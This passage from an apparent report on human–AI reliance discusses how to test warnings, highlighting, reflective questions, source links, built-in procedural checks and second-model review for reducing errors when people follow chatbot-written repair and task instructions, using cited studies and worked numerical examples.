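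People may also take on riskier jobs, such as rewiring a socket instead of changing a bulb, because the easier jobs went well. A study that compares two models by giving both groups of users the same tasks can't detect this. The evaluator would need to let people choose their own jobs for some months and record what they attempt and how it turns out.

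## Testing warnings, sources and built-in checks

Most procedures people follow are correct, so a remedy for the wrong ones can easily do more harm than good. A warning that stops some drivers from overtightening wheel nuts may make others distrust the right torque or give up on the job. To see both effects, an evaluator can randomly give people instructions with or without the remedy, and with either the correct step or the wrong one. The main outcome should be the state of the finished work, because people can notice more errors without making fewer faults. The value of the remedy is then:

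net benefit = (faults prevented × cost of a fault) − (right steps spoiled × cost of spoiling one) − (extra minutes × value of a minute)

Few published studies measure all three parts, and most record what people answered instead of what they did.

### Warnings and highlighting

The most detailed evidence on general warnings comes from three experiments on a simulated medical task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had people diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, always those with one particular 60-to-40 mix of dark and light cells. In the first experiment, the warning said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

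| Experiment | Participants | Errors with a warning | Errors without a warning | Errors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 2 | 198 | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| 3 | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The table covers only the samples that the AI got wrong. The second and third experiments used the same warning, but the difference in the third could easily have been due to chance. An average of the two, weighted by number of participants, suggests that the warning prevented errors on about 8% of these samples. Even with a warning, people in the third experiment did far worse than those who had no AI.

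Afterwards, 85% of those with a warning and 81% of those without one said they had detected errors in the AI's advice.

The warnings did little harm where the AI was right. In the third experiment, people with a warning got 5% of these equally difficult samples wrong, compared with 3% for people with AI but no warning and 13% for people without AI. A two-sentence warning takes only seconds to read, so any longer delay would come from the checking it prompts.

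Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and they made errors on 20% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error over accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings wasn't significant.

These results are probably better than a chatbot's small print would achieve. The warning had a screen to itself, whereas the farmer in Chuzhou never noticed the small print in his app. Everyone could also check the AI by looking at the cells, but a driver without a manual can't tell whether a torque figure is right by looking at the wheel.

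*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies for overreliance: a disclaimer, highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and guidance that didn't state the answer. The 400 participants solved law-school admission puzzles and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with the AI's advice. All three remedies reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people use less of the AI's advice, good or bad. Only the disclaimer helped people judge when to rely on the AI, and only on the puzzles. Withholding the answer made people take significantly longer.

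Highlighting had the weakest effect on reliance in that study, but an earlier field experiment had more encouraging results. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes how Accenture and MIT had 140 Accenture researchers write summaries from ChatGPT's output. Some saw highlights on correct passages, possible errors and omissions, some saw them only on possible errors and omissions, and some saw none. Full highlighting helped people find errors and omissions but made them slower. Chakraborty, an Accenture executive, thinks highlighting only errors and omissions best balanced accuracy and speed, but gives no figures for either.

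The two studies' results may differ because of how the highlights were chosen. Accenture's came from a hypothetical tool, so they may have marked errors that the researchers already knew about, while Bo and colleagues based theirs on the model's own uncertainty. Highlights, like the wording of doubt, help only if they are in the right places. A model that is confident in a wrong torque value won't highlight it, and the lack of a highlight might reassure the reader. An evaluator should therefore test the highlights that the real system produces.

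### Questions and lessons

A chatbot can also ask people to think about its plan before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. One group had to say what a step assumed about the task, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

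People asked to consider assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than those asked to consider what might go wrong. But they didn't accept significantly fewer than people who were asked no questions, so the study doesn't clearly show that asking helps. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound plans. The questions didn't noticeably increase the overall workload people reported, although this doesn't measure time spent.

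A statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants reverses the unadjusted ranking, with accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group without questions. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, because in the same model people also do better on faulty plans than on sound ones, contrary to the raw data. If so, the adjusted result supports asking about assumptions.

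In car repair instructions, the question "What does this step assume about your car?" might help a driver notice a value that is right for a different car model. It would probably be less helpful for catching a wrong unit, because the driver could answer correctly and still have no reason to doubt the number.

Teaching people where a model fails has a similar limitation. Stringham and colleagues tested lessons of this kind, after which people became better at predicting the model's failures in ten subjects but worse in four. For questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied lessons that didn't fit. Each session took up to 75 minutes, including the tests.

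Such lessons also go out of date. On one set of maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, and these made up 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such type, which made up 11% of its errors, so someone who had learned to watch for it would still have met the other 89%. A lesson about kinds of information, such as "look up any number that depends on the exact model", might last longer.

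### Links to sources

Unlike a general warning, a link gives the reader a quick way to check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) first observed 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, someone reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

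People who check sources may just be more careful, so the researchers then ran a randomised experiment. Each participant answered eight factual questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them, and half of the answers came with links. The links reduced reliance on wrong answers and helped people when the AI was right. This is a better result than that of Bo and colleagues, whose participants avoided bad advice partly by ignoring good advice.

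Opening a link takes more time than reading a warning, and links may mislead people who don't open them. In the observational study, people generally became more confident when they saw sources, except when the links were broken or the sources looked poor. An evaluator should record whether people open each link and how long they spend on the page. Some test links should lead to a manual for a slightly different product, because a real page can support a value that is wrong for the reader's product.

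### Checks written into the procedure

All of these remedies are meant to make the reader doubt a wrong step. The alternative is to write the procedure so that mistakes become visible, or do less damage, even when the reader trusts every step.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| State the expected result of a step | "A settings panel should open. If it doesn't, these steps may be for another version." |
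| Pause before an irreversible step | "Spray one row and wait two days before treating the rest of the field." |
| Add a functional check at the end | "Brush soapy water on the gas joint and look for bubbles before lighting the barbecue." |
| Point to the manufacturer's value | "Use the wheel-nut torque in your owner's manual." |

These remedies rely on people's tendency to follow instructions. A farmer who trusts the app completely will spray the wrong weedkiller, but may also follow its instruction to spray one row first. In Chuzhou the damage showed the next day, so a test row could have saved almost the entire crop.

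The expected-result line might have helped the PowerPoint users who blamed themselves for not finding a menu option. People seem to want this kind of information. In a preliminary study with six people, Ye and colleagues found that participants often paused because they were unsure whether they had done a step correctly, not because they had forgotten the next one, and asked questions such as "Is this right?" and "Can I move on?"

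In the earlier harm estimate, people made about 56 faults by following subtle errors. Suppose the procedures now include a functional check, 80% of people do it, and it leads them to repair 70% of their faults. About 25 faults would remain (56 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7)), even if nobody got better at spotting errors in the text. The 80% and 70% are invented. There seem to be no published trials of the four remedies in AI-written procedures, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning and on practice in fields such as aviation.

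A check can miss an error if it tests the wrong thing. After the Colgan Air mechanics reversed the trim, their test showed that it moved but not that it moved the wrong way. Telling people only to pause and "make sure you are ready" would probably achieve little, because anyone who believes the instructions will already think they are ready. Checks also take time even when the procedure is correct, as it usually is, and people may skip checks that never seem to find anything.

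#### When the same model writes the step and its check

A model that thinks the torque is 100 foot-pounds may add, "Recheck each nut at 100 foot-pounds." Overtightened nuts will pass that check.

A check is safer when its result doesn't depend on the assumption behind the step. Soapy water will bubble at a leaking gas joint even if the model's instructions for the joint were wrong. The owner's manual gives the carmaker's torque even if the model mixed up two units. A model can still write a bad check of this kind, for example by naming the wrong joint, but it would have to make a second mistake.

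A wrong check can also lead people to spoil correct work, for instance if the instructions say a joint should turn freely when it shouldn't. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, found a related effect when 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations attached to correct AI advice made people perform worse, both with the AI and later on their own. People may therefore learn something false from a faulty explanation even when the step itself is right.

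A trial should cover these combinations by pairing correct and wrong steps with correct and wrong checks. The evaluator also needs to know how often each pairing occurs. To estimate this, the evaluator could have the chatbot write several hundred procedures with checks, then ask experts what share of the wrong steps would pass their accompanying checks.

### Checks by a second model

A second model can check instructions in seconds, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often when both models were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. The most accurate model available may therefore catch fewer of the first model's mistakes than its accuracy score suggests.

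*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

To see why this matters, suppose two models each give a wrong torque for 5% of cars. If *p* is that error rate and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

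chance that the second model is wrong when the first is = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, the second model is wrong on only 5% of the cars that the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 it is wrong on 24% of them, and with 0.77, the average in the forecasting study, on 78%. The 78% is not an estimate for repair instructions, because forecasting errors are of a different kind. The two models may also give different wrong values, in which case comparing their answers would still reveal a problem.

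An evaluator should test the second model on errors the first model made on its own. The second model is less likely to share an error planted by the experimenters, so planted errors would overstate how often it catches mistakes. The test also needs correct steps, to count false alarms. Giving the second model the manufacturer's manual will probably help more than choosing a different developer's model, because the manual contains information that both models may lack.

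### A warning or the owner's manual?

For the wheel nuts, an evaluator could compare a general warning with an instruction to look up the torque. The instruction could appear alongside the chatbot's figure or replace it. Suppose that, as in the earlier invented example, 70% of drivers overtighten the nuts with a wrong figure and 10% with the right one. Also assume that drivers who look up the torque do as well as those given the right figure, and that 25% of drivers who get no figure and don't look it up overtighten the nuts, the same share as in the group that used web search.

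| Version | Drivers who look it up | Overtighten, per 1,000, if 1 figure in 20 is wrong | Overtighten, per 1,000, if 1 figure in 4 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0% | 130 | 250 |
| General warning | 10% | 127 | 235 |
| "Check the manual", figure kept | 40% | 118 | 190 |
| "Use the value in the manual", no figure | 60% | 160 | 160 |

When the chatbot is usually right, leaving out its figure does more harm than good, because many drivers don't find the correct number elsewhere. Leaving it out is best only if more than one figure in six is wrong, so the right wording depends on the model's error rate for that kind of value.

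When one figure in 20 is wrong, keeping the figure and adding the instruction prevents 12 faults, compared with 3 for the warning. If each lookup takes five minutes, both remedies take about 167 minutes of drivers' time per fault prevented. The instruction prevents more faults only because more people act on it. A general warning could also lead people to check steps that don't need checking.

Testing the warning requires a much larger trial than testing the instruction. Among drivers with a wrong figure, the instruction lowers overtightening from 70% to 46%, which a trial could detect with about 63 attempts per group. The warning lowers it only to 64%, which would take about 960 attempts per group to detect. A small trial might therefore miss the warning's small effect.

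The 10%, 40% and 60% are guesses, and they are the main thing the trial should measure. The evaluator should leave the manual where drivers would normally find it, such as the glovebox or the carmaker's website. If it lies open on the workbench, far more people will use it than would at the roadside.

### Should the model, the user or the procedure change?

Making the model more accurate protects every reader, including those who never check anything, and takes none of their time. It would probably reduce faults even if readers became less careful. But a more accurate model will still make some mistakes, probably on obscure products, and it won't always have information about which version of a product someone owns.

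More careful users would be safer with any source, including old web pages and other chatbots. Users can also see the label on the part, which the chatbot often can't. But beginners, who most need to be careful, often don't know what to check. The experiments on warnings and questions also give little reason to expect a large effect from asking for more care.

Engineers in dangerous industries often take the third approach and design the work so that one error doesn't cause an accident. This works even for readers who don't notice the error, but it makes procedures longer. Some jobs also have no practical check. A driver at home can't tell whether a wheel stud has stretched, so the procedure has to give the correct torque in the first place.

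A trial could test all three by giving people instructions from an older or a newer model, with or without a warning, and with or without built-in checks. These results would favour each approach:

- *A more accurate model:* people using the newer model leave far fewer faults, and adding a warning or checks makes little further difference. The advantage should last when people choose their own jobs.
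- *A more careful user:* the warning reduces faults without making people abandon correct steps, and still does so after they have followed 20 sound procedures.
- *A more tolerant procedure:* the checks reduce faults even though people are no more likely to notice the error before acting, and most people still do the checks after several weeks.

The best approach may differ between jobs. A leak test takes a minute and catches mistakes whatever their cause, so it would be worth including even if the model were very accurate. For wheel nuts, a better model and a pointer to the manual are more promising.
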